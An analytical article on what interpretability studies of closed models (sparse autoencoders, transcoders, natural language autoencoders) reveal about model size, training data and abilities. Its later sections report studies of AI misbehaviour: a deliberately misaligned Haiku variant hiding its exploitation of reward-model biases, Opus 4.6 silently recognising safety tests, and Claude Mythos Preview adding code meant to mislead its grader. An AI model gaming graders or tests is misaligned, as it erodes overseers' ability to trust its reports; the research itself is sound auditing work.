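OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their closed models but withheld nearly everything that the Gemma Scope 2 files contain. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the circuit-tracing method of Ameisen and colleagues to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

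| Study and model | Hidden dimension | Depth | Compute | Dictionary size | Trained tools released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | Withheld | "5/6 of the way" into the network | Loss expressed as a share of GPT-4's own training compute | 16 million features | For GPT-2 Small only; a feature viewer for GPT-4 |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | Withheld; appears only as the symbol $D$ | Middle layer | Units left off certain plots | 1, 4 and 34 million features | None; web pages showing features with example texts |
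| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Withheld | Withheld; graphs do not place features by layer | Cost estimates for open-weight Gemma 2 models, in the companion paper | 30 million features across all layers | None for Haiku; a code library for open-weight models |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, three Claude models | Withheld | Two-thirds of the way through | Progress measured by reconstruction quality | No dictionary; the tool writes text | For open models only |

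Anthropic also kept back the lens matrices from its July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All the studies that used a dictionary gave its size. There was little reason to withhold it, because the number of features is a poor guide to the model's size. Templeton and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of three sizes on one model, the largest 32 times as big as the smallest. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, but a rival would need comparable models of known size to estimate a model's size from this.

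Only Templeton and colleagues explain what they left out and why. They call Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and say they withheld or simplified the model's size, the units on some plots and the details of its tokenizer. They kept the same statement in a version posted in May 2026, more than two years after the model came out. Anthropic has been less strict about the tokenizer since the first version. Lindsey and colleagues list some of Haiku's special tokens, including two that mark capital letters and one for a new line.

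### Why a plot can need its units removed

It's easy to see why a developer would withhold a matrix with $d$ columns. The missing units look fussier, but a compute figure can disclose almost as much. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. An SAE has about $2md$ parameters, so training it on $T$ tokens takes roughly

$$C \approx 6 \times 2md \times T = 12\,m\,d\,T$$

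operations. Templeton and colleagues plotted the best number of features and the best number of training steps against compute. If they had printed all three in real units, along with the number of tokens per step, any reader could have solved for $d$.

The same calculation works for cross-layer transcoders, and it's possible to check it. According to Ameisen and colleagues, these have about $L/2$ times as many parameters in the decoder as in the encoder. With $F$ features in total, the training compute is then:

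$$C \approx 6\,T\,F\,d\,\left(1 + \tfrac{L}{2}\right)$$

They estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features on a billion tokens for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. Dividing by $6TF$ gives 31,700 for the product $d(1 + L/2)$. This is within 2 per cent of the true product, 32,256, since the model has 26 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,304. Their estimate for the 9-billion-parameter model gives a product within 3 per cent of the true one.

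For their largest Haiku transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues give the number of features (30 million) and the number of training tokens (about 16 billion). If they had also given the training compute, readers could have calculated the same product for Haiku with one division. They based their compute estimates on Gemma 2 instead, which showed other researchers how much compute the method needs without revealing that product for Haiku.

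Other routine details can reveal the model's width. Templeton and colleagues rescale activations so that their average squared length equals the hidden dimension, $d$. An SAE that leaves 35 per cent of the squared length unexplained then has an average error of $0.35d$, so a raw error figure could reveal $d$. Gao and colleagues divide their errors by the error of a trivial guess, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained. Both choices cancel the width. Gao and colleagues also set one training setting to a power of two close to half the hidden dimension, so a printed value of 4,096 would suggest a width of around 8,000.

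Relative depth is much safer to disclose. Gao and colleagues describe layer 8 of GPT-2 Small as three-quarters of the way through the network, which is exact because layer 8 is the ninth of twelve, counting from zero. If their figure of "5/6" for GPT-4 is also exact, its number of layers is a multiple of six. But they may have rounded, and many plausible depths are multiples of six.

### Tools that contain the model

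Releasing a natural language autoencoder for a closed model would disclose far more than the model's dimensions, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, keeps the full architecture. The other half, which rebuilds the activations, stops at the layer they come from, which is two-thirds of the way up in the Claude models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on activations paired with written summaries, because the plain copies made training unstable and the verbaliser produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point. This training changes the weights but preserves the architecture, including details that a transcoder hides, such as the number of neurons or experts. It probably also preserves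 most of what the original model had learned.

Someone who downloaded a verbaliser for Opus 4.6 would therefore have a modified Opus 4.6. They could run it on ordinary prompts or retrain it for general use, and Anthropic could not monitor them or withdraw access. It is uncertain how much of the original's ability they would recover, but starting from those weights would save them most of the cost of training a model. An SAE for the same layer would be useless as a language model.

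The text that an autoencoder produces doesn't disclose the model's architecture in this way, because it doesn't show the model's hidden dimension. Anthropic can run the tool privately and publish the descriptions, as it did for its Claude models. Outsiders can try the method on several open models through an interactive site that Anthropic set up with Neuronpedia.

### Do these facts matter?

One objection to keeping a model's measurements secret is that nobody can rebuild the model from them. Gemma 3's width and depth are public, but they don't help anyone reproduce its 27 billion trained values without data and a great deal of computing. Competent engineers can also choose a sensible width for their own model without knowing a rival's. The objection seems right for the hidden dimension alone, and Finlayson and colleagues made much the same argument after measuring GPT-3.5 Turbo from outside.

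Total size is more useful to a rival. Training cost depends on a model's size and the amount of training text, and running cost depends on how many parameters each token uses. A competitor who knew these numbers could estimate the developer's profit margin, or judge whether a better model came from more computing power or from better methods. If a small closed model outperformed much larger ones, rivals would learn that improving their data or training might help more than building a larger model.

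A rival can also combine partial facts to infer something that none of them would show alone. Suppose a leaked width and depth imply 60 billion parameters for an ordinary design, while Li's method estimates a total of 600 billion. Even allowing for that method's margin of error, the total is probably at least 200 billion, so the model is very likely a mixture of experts. Similarly, if two successive models had the same width and depth, a rival might suspect that the developer had built the second on the first, and could test this by comparing their mistakes.

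These are modest commercial advantages, and they fade as models age. A rival would probably have gained little in 2026 from knowing the exact size of Claude 3 Sonnet. But a developer also loses little by withholding such facts, as long as the omissions don't undermine the research.

### Which omissions cost science little

Removing the units from a compute axis takes very little information away from the reader. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that SAE error falls roughly as a power law, $aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is compute. If a developer divides every compute figure by a secret constant, $a$ changes but $b$ stays the same, so a reader can still see how quickly error falls as compute increases. The reader can't tell how much compute a particular result would take, so compute estimates for open-weight models are a good supplement.

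Readers lose even less when a report gives a tool's relative depth instead of its layer number. To repeat an experiment on another model, researchers need to know that the tool was, for example, halfway through the original model. A raw layer number would mean little to them without the total number of layers. Dividing errors by a baseline helps readers compare models of different widths.

Leaving out depth altogether is a greater loss to readers. Ameisen and colleagues arrange features by layer in their graphs of the 18-layer research model, so a reader can see which steps come early and which come late. The Haiku graphs don't arrange features this way. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models sometimes fail at two-step questions because the second step happens too late in the network, but a reader can't look for that failure in a graph without depths. Rough relative positions,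 such as "first third" or "last third", would have restored much of the information while disclosing little about the number of layers.

The most serious omission is the trained tools. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether their features faithfully capture what the model computes, and outsiders can't run their own checks on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues offered a partial substitute by releasing tools for GPT-2 Small and reporting that the experiments they ran on both GPT-2 Small and GPT-4 gave qualitatively similar results. But the public tools are least informative about the features that most need checking, because most of the GPT-2 features seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen examples, whereas for GPT-4 many such examples didn't fit a single meaning.

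## Can a model's training data be inferred from its published features?

A model learns its concepts from its training data, so a list of its features gives clues about that data. Pretraining uses an enormous body of general text, such as web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then uses much smaller collections to shape how the model behaves, for instance as a chat assistant. Developers usually keep both datasets secret, and a rival would probably rather know about them than about the model's width.

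Two other collections of text complicate the inference. Researchers train an SAE on the model's activations on one corpus, and they may search another for passages to show beside each feature. Neither corpus has to be the model's training data.

### Example texts

A developer would leak training data most directly by publishing features with example passages from its private corpus. Templeton and colleagues avoided this when they published features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They took their text examples from the Pile, a public research collection (excluding its "books3" portion), and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They chose their example images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

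Many of the printed examples look like film subtitles or posts on the technology forum Hacker News. The Pile contains both, so the examples would look the same whether or not Anthropic had trained Claude on such text.

The public examples come from The Pile and Common Crawl, which don't include the human-assistant dialogues that Anthropic used for fine-tuning. Templeton and colleagues warn that these examples may therefore not show clearly what features specific to those dialogues do. A developer could avoid this problem by writing new dialogues to use as examples.

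The outputs of experiments also need checking. When Templeton and colleagues used a feature for code errors to alter Sonnet's behaviour, the model invented an error message containing a real person's name, which they redacted. The name most likely came from Sonnet's training text.

Liu and Deng also show a way to interpret a feature without example texts. They compare the feature's two vectors with the model's token matrices to find which tokens activate the feature and which tokens it makes more likely. This avoids any confusion about where the examples came from, but outsiders don't have a closed model's token matrices, and a final layer extracted through an API would not line up with the dictionary's coordinates.

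### Whether a concept has a feature

A developer can choose which examples to publish but has less control over which concepts get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept gets one depends closely on how often it appears in the data. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing names with few other meanings. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the name and took the five most active features. Sonnet described what activates each feature, and a human judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers then counted how often each name appeared in a sample used as a proxy for the SAE's training data.

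Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was similar across the four categories, and it fell as the dictionary grew. In each dictionary it was slightly below one divided by the number of "live" features, meaning those that were active at least once in a test on 10 million tokens. The live counts and thresholds below follow from the published shares of dead features:

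| Dictionary size | Dead features | Live features | One divided by live features, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | about 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | about 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | about 85 |

An SAE with a limited number of features reduces its error most by using them for common concepts, because each feature helps only when its concept comes up. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need about a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

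Suppose a rival suspects that a developer has licensed a large geology archive. The developer publishes a list of features from a dictionary with 11.7 million live features, and the list includes one for a rare mineral. The mineral is mentioned 20 times per billion tokens in ordinary web text, well below the threshold of 85, but would be mentioned 200 times per billion with the archive included. Assume that the chance of the mineral having a feature is 15 per cent at the lower frequency and 75 per cent at the higher one. These two percentages are invented, but they fit the general shape of the published curve.

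The feature is five times as likely if the developer has the archive. If the rival started out thinking this was 10 per cent likely, the estimate should rise to:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90 \times 0.15} \approx 36\%$$

If the feature were missing, the estimate would fall to about 3 per cent. One mineral provides limited evidence, but a list of features covers many. If eight of ten such minerals had features, and each mineral were independent evidence, the estimate would rise above 99.9 per cent.

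That last figure implies far too much certainty, because the ten minerals are not independent. If the SAE's training data contained a lot of geology, the SAE would produce features for all ten, whatever the model had trained on. The calculation describes the SAE's training data, and it applies to the model's only if the two are similar. For Claude 3 Sonnet they were very similar, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell which one produced the pattern. They offer no evidence that the inference would work if the SAE were trained on different data.

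A missing feature is weak evidence that a topic was missing from the training data. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, along with dozens of streets in many of them, yet in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. A model can also represent something by combining broader features, as it could for New York City with "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Even a successful inference from features might add little, because a rival could learn more about a model's knowledge of geology by asking it geology questions through the API.

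### How finely a subject is split

Large dictionaries often use several features for a subject that a small one covers with a single feature. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A reader might take eleven features for one city as a sign that Anthropic's data contained a lot about it.

The number of live features also grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. San Francisco therefore accounted for roughly one in every million live features in both, and a slightly smaller share in the middle one. In this example, the raw count of San Francisco features mostly reflects the size of the dictionary.

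A comparison within one dictionary would be more informative. If San Francisco had eleven features and a similar city had two, the difference might reflect the data. But the reader would have to decide which features are about San Francisco. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include Alcatraz and the Presidio, followed by Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and then tourist attractions in France and Scotland. Templeton and colleagues did not test whether such counts follow the amount of text on a subject. They probably do to some extent, but again the text could be from the tool's corpus rather than the model's training data.

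### How much comes from the tool's own corpus

Experiments on a model that Anthropic deliberately misaligned show how much the tool's corpus can matter. The model is a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose pretraining data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

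In earlier work, an SAE trained on the same data as the model helped investigators uncover the reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained an SAE on generic text. It had features for individual quirks, including the one involving chocolate, but none for the concept of reward-model bias. The model had learned that concept from documents in its training data, but the SAE's training text didn't include them.

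An SAE can also find features for things the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights, which have learned nothing from any data. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained models. Any subject matter in these features must come from the text that the researchers ran through the model. The features tend to be simple, such as those for a single token, so an abstract feature is better evidence that the model has learned something.

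To make SAEs less dependent on outside text, *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains them on text that the model generates itself, which makes the features more consistent from one training run to the next. This might be a mistake for a developer that wants to keep its training data private, because a model's own text follows the patterns it learned in training. The resulting features would probably reveal more about the private data than features from a public corpus.

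### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same model and text can learn different features when only the random seed, which sets their starting weights, differs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely matched those of a feature in the other SAE. For SAEs with 131,000 features on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 per cent, and about 35 per cent of the features in one run had no match in any of eight others.

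One of the Pythia runs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest match in another run was barely similar and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, which includes a large collection of American court opinions. Someone who read only the first run's dictionary could have correctly guessed that the data included such opinions, while someone who read only the second's might have missed the clue. Finding an odd, specific feature is therefore better evidence about the training data than not finding one.

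In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. On average, features reappeared about 75 per cent of the time, but most reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and 39 per cent of them had labels about fragments of words, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. As a group, the unstable features still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs largely divided up the same region in different ways.

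A rival could use these findings to decide which features to trust. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88 per cent accuracy when Gerasimov and colleagues gave it only each feature's label. This suggests that instability would inconvenience the rival but not stop it, at least for a small model. But these SAEs had 16,384 features each. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary is about 2,000 times that size, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share fewer features.

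The amount of text used to train an SAE also affects which features it learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. For one type of SAE on a Gemma 2 model, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched a feature learned from 500 million, compared with 29 per cent of those learned from 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less text often reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million tokens. Good reconstruction scores therefore don't show that training the SAE again on more text would produce the same features.

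### Features that most models share

A feature that nearly every model has can't reveal anything about one developer's data. In the geology example, such a feature would be equally likely with or without the archive, so the rival's estimate would stay at 10 per cent.

Many features seem to be of this kind. Lan, Torr and colleagues found that SAEs trained on different language models have similar feature spaces (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). When they randomised the models' weights, they found little similarity, so most of the resemblance comes from what the models learned rather than from the text used to study them.

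Claude 3 Sonnet's features for Albert Einstein, the Golden Gate Bridge and bugs in code suggest that Anthropic trained it on general text and code, which outsiders would already have assumed. To find the features that set Sonnet apart, a rival would need dictionaries for comparable models, trained on the same corpus as Sonnet's dictionary. Even then, some of the differences would be due to the random seed.

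### Traces of fine-tuning

Researchers can learn much more about training data when they have activations from a model both before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions. They recorded the activations halfway up the model for the first five tokens and averaged the differences at each position:

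$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation for token $j$ of passage $i$, and $N$ is 10,000. The passages are unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning had changed the model's activations only on that subject, the average difference would contain little of interest.

The activation difference pointed clearly to the subject of the training data. The researchers translated it into vocabulary words, and also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had been trained on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something like a baking manual. Another model had developed a preference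 for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

To measure how much this helps, the researchers had a GPT-5 agent try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had trained on. Some agents received the results of the analysis, and others could only send prompts to the two versions of the model:

| What the agent had | Identified the broad aim | Also identified many of the details |
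|---|---|---|
| Analysis and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Analysis and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no analysis | 39% | 1% |

These are good results, but the models' fine-tuning data was easy to infer. It dealt with a single narrow subject, so a model could reduce its training loss by representing that subject constantly. The broad fine-tuning used to make a chat assistant left little or no trace. Mixing in one unrelated passage for every ten on the subject weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of both, no agent could reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. A commercial model's fine-tuning data is usually far more varied than these mixtures.

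The method also requires running the same text through both versions of the model and comparing the activations. Developers of closed models don't release the weights needed to do this, so a feature list or dictionary from them is not enough. Companies are most exposed when they fine-tune an open-weight model on narrow private data and then publish the result, because anyone can download both versions and apply the method. The leak comes from the companies' own weights, but a published interpretability method makes it easier to exploit.

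### Recovering text from activations

Raw activations are riskier to share than a dictionary because they can reveal the text that produced them. A language model processes text from left to right, so the first token's activation depends only on that token, the second's on the first two, and so on. Someone with the model's weights can try every token in the vocabulary as the first one, keep the one that reproduces the shared activation, and do the same for each later token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a document of 1,000 tokens needs at most 100 million trials, which takes little compute by the standards of AI research. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm of this type that recovers the exact input.

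Recovering text from a closed model's activations is harder without the weights. A rival would have to train a separate model to turn activations into text, using examples of text paired with its activations. A developer that released activations for public documents to help other researchers would supply those examples.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in text, sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word without being instructed to. Each description is less than 500 tokens long, so it can't reproduce a long document. Some apparent quotations, such as "Wearing my white jacket" in one example, are also invented.

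In both cases, the recovered text is whatever somebody ran through the model, so it is training data only if the developer ran training data through it. Activations computed on FineWeb, a public dataset, would reveal nothing private, but activations computed on a secret fine-tuning set could reveal much of that set. Activations collected from real use could also expose customers' conversations.

### Auditing a model without its data

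Natural language autoencoders can also reveal things a model learned in training that appear nowhere in the text it is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the misaligned Haiku variant. They trained the tool on generic text, with none of the invented Oxford documents, and had an AI agent use it to look for the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Some of the tool's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models, and a few named the Oxford study.

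According to Anthropic, agents with the tool and no access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The tool also had to be attached at the right depth. The output of a version attached two-thirds of the way up the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

This result does not have the problem with SAEs, because the special documents were not in the tool's corpus. But the tool starts as a copy of the model, so it begins with whatever the model learned from those documents. The experiment shows that someone with access to a model's weights can sometimes learn about its training data without seeing the data. A rival with only Anthropic's published descriptions could not have run the experiment.

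The investigators also succeeded in a realistic case. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Chinese or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often before anything in the text indicated this. Anthropic's staff guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the data.

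Anyone can now read in the published explanation that Anthropic's fine-tuning data contained a batch of badly translated examples, so a rival doesn't need to infer it. This disclosure is harmless, and perhaps useful to other laboratories as a warning. But a research paper that traces a behaviour to its cause will often have to describe some training data. A developer can review that kind of disclosure more easily than the contents of a dictionary with millions of features.

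### Tokenizers and rare tokens

Outsiders have learned more about some developers' data from tokenizers than from features. A common way to build a tokenizer is to start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, which shows which pairs were more common in the text the developer used.

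As a simplified example, suppose a developer built its tokenizer from English prose and computer code, and a rival wants to know the share of code, $a$. The rival counts three pairs in public samples of each:

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of prose | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| "th" | 30 | 5 |
| two spaces | 2 | 40 |
| ");" | 0 | 35 |

The tokenizer merges two spaces first, then "th", then ");". Two spaces must therefore have been at least as common as "th" in the mixture:

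$$40a + 2(1-a) \;\geq\; 5a + 30(1-a)$$

The code share is therefore at least 44 per cent. Since "th" was merged before ");", the same reasoning shows that it is at most 50 per cent. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each one narrows the range further.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *Data Mixture Inference* and checked it on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. They then applied it to commercial tokenizers and estimated that about 39 per cent of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English. For the GPT-3.5 and Claude tokenizers, they estimated that about 60 per cent of the text was code. No published feature list has produced such precise estimates for a closed model. The method shares a weakness with SAEs, since a developer can build a tokenizer from a different mixture than it uses to train the model.

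Rare tokens can help show whether a model was trained on a particular piece of text. A token's vector in the model's input table changes during training, mostly when the token appears. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, a post on the blog fi-le, compared the lengths of these vectors in the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. Some of the tokens that stood out were Chinese spam phrases from adult websites, and GPT-5 appeared to recognise a few of them when prompted. This suggests that OpenAI's training data included such text. The analysis used the input table, which comes with every open-weight model, and did not use an SAE.

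### What a test of feature lists would require

Every demonstrated method of inferring training data uses something more revealing than a list of features. Finding traces of fine-tuning requires activations from two versions of a model. Exact recovery of text requires activations and weights, and the audit required a tool made from the model. Tokenizer analysis requires the merge list, which many developers publish for practical reasons. Inferences from missing features, rare features or subjects split into many narrow features are plausible, but none of the studies of feature lists has used them to discover and confirm a hidden fact about a model's data.

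An experiment could show whether training data can be inferred from published features. Researchers could train several small models that differ only in their data, for example with and without a geology archive, and then train sparse autoencoders on all of them using the same public corpus and several random seeds. Judges would try to work out from the feature lists alone which models had the archive. They should also try questioning the models directly, to see whether the feature lists reveal anything more.

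## What do studies of a frontier model's inner workings reveal about its abilities?

A circuit study can show competitors how a model does a task, and sometimes reveal an ability that doesn't appear in the model's output at all. Competitors with access to the model can already measure how often it succeeds at a task by running benchmarks, so a study discloses something new only where it goes beyond what benchmarks could show them.

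Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". A benchmark would record the same correct answer whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised the whole sentence in training. A model that works out the state first is more likely to cope with combinations of facts it has never seen together.

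### Hidden steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas also contributed. Because the graph describes a simplified replacement for the model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

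When Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it to fit. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the next line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases.

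To add 36 and 59, Haiku used parallel routes. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active when Haiku was predicting the publication year of a journal's 36th volume in an academic citation. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

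A competitor could have learned some of this by prompting the model. Anyone can check whether a model merely memorised the Dallas answer by asking similar questions about hundreds of obscure towns. It is harder to find out this way whether the model plans its rhymes, because a planned couplet and a lucky improvised one can look identical. Prompting is also unlikely to reveal the parallel routes the model uses to add numbers, since the model's own account of its method was wrong.

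Lindsey and colleagues also measured how much a model reuses its features across languages. They ran paragraphs and their translations through Haiku and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If an English paragraph activated 100 features and its French translation activated 80, with 60 in common, the overlap would be 60 out of 120, or 50 per cent. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. A rival could not learn this from the models' scores on translated benchmarks, because equal scores in two languages would not show whether a model used the same features for both.

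The researchers describe these cases as existence proofs, which show that Haiku sometimes uses such methods but not how often. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among those successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their transcoder missed some of the features. A benchmark, by contrast, gives a success rate over a fixed set of questions but doesn't explain any of the answers.

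### Unspoken awareness of being tested

By 2026, Anthropic could look for such hidden processes in larger models with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the tool's descriptions again suggested that the model was planning "rabbit" at the line break. The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the second half of the tool to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and called the difference between the two $\Delta$. They then changed the model's own activation $h$ at the line break:

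$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the size of $h$. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended lines with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, but the experiment suggests that findings from a small, older model can hold for a larger, newer one.

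The same tool gave evidence that Opus 4.6 often recognised safety tests and benchmarks without saying so. The researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. For comparison, the tool flagged two of 50 conversations from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, and both were about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, gives a rate of 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent for real conversations on claude.ai.

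These rates depend heavily on the counting rule. With 50 tokens sampled per response, a tool that wrongly detected awareness at one token in a thousand would mislabel about 5 per cent of responses as aware. The same sample would miss real awareness 36 per cent of the time if it appeared at only 2 per cent of a response's tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem to have had this second problem with a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote about being tested more often than the tool detected awareness, apparently because the relevant passages were a small part of long responses.

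The researchers therefore use the figures only for comparison. The comparisons are consistent with the tool detecting real awareness. The rate rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested and fell when they pushed them away from it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one.

A competitor would have had trouble learning this by using Opus 4.6. It could show the model a finished conversation and ask whether it looked like a test, but the model might notice clues it had missed the first time, or answer dishonestly. A competitor learns from the published result that good behaviour in Anthropic's tests may not fully reflect behaviour in real use. It also learns that some of the descriptions mentioned SWE-bench by name, so the model's coding score might partly reflect familiarity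 with the benchmark. A competitor would have little reason to want its own models to recognise tests, because that would make its tests less reliable too.

Anthropic's audits also found faults. In one test of Opus 4.6, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it received the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this. A customer who checked the tool's output could have seen the discrepancy but would have had to guess the cause.

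Claude Mythos Preview showed a more troubling fault during training, when it broke an instruction not to use macros and added a line of code stating that it hadn't used any. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model meant the line to mislead whatever was grading the task, though this intent didn't appear in its written output. The example comes from a training transcript, which customers never see. It shows competitors that Anthropic trained the model on graded tasks, which they would already expect, and that the model tried to fool the grader, which is a useful warning.

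The researchers also tested Opus 4.6 with a hidden instruction containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. This result appears impossible to reproduce through the public API, so outsiders probably couldn't have found it by prompting. But the result changed with small details of the prompt, so it isn't strong evidence of how the model normally behaves.

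The descriptions contain false details, so the exact wording of any single one is unreliable. The autoencoders recovered only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the models' activations, and running them on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In the audit of the misaligned Haiku variant, the tool helped investigators find the root cause but did not help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. The variant is not a commercial model, so a competitor would learn little from this result.

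### Reasoning that a model doesn't write out

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they can also take several reasoning steps internally while producing a single token. Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of these steps. *Anthropic's New Paper* (2026), a summary of the study by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the lens as needing little compute. The lens revealed a small, changing set of words that named the concepts the model was reasoning with. These words were neither copied from the prompt nor predictions of the next token. In the Dallas example, "Texas" would be such a word.

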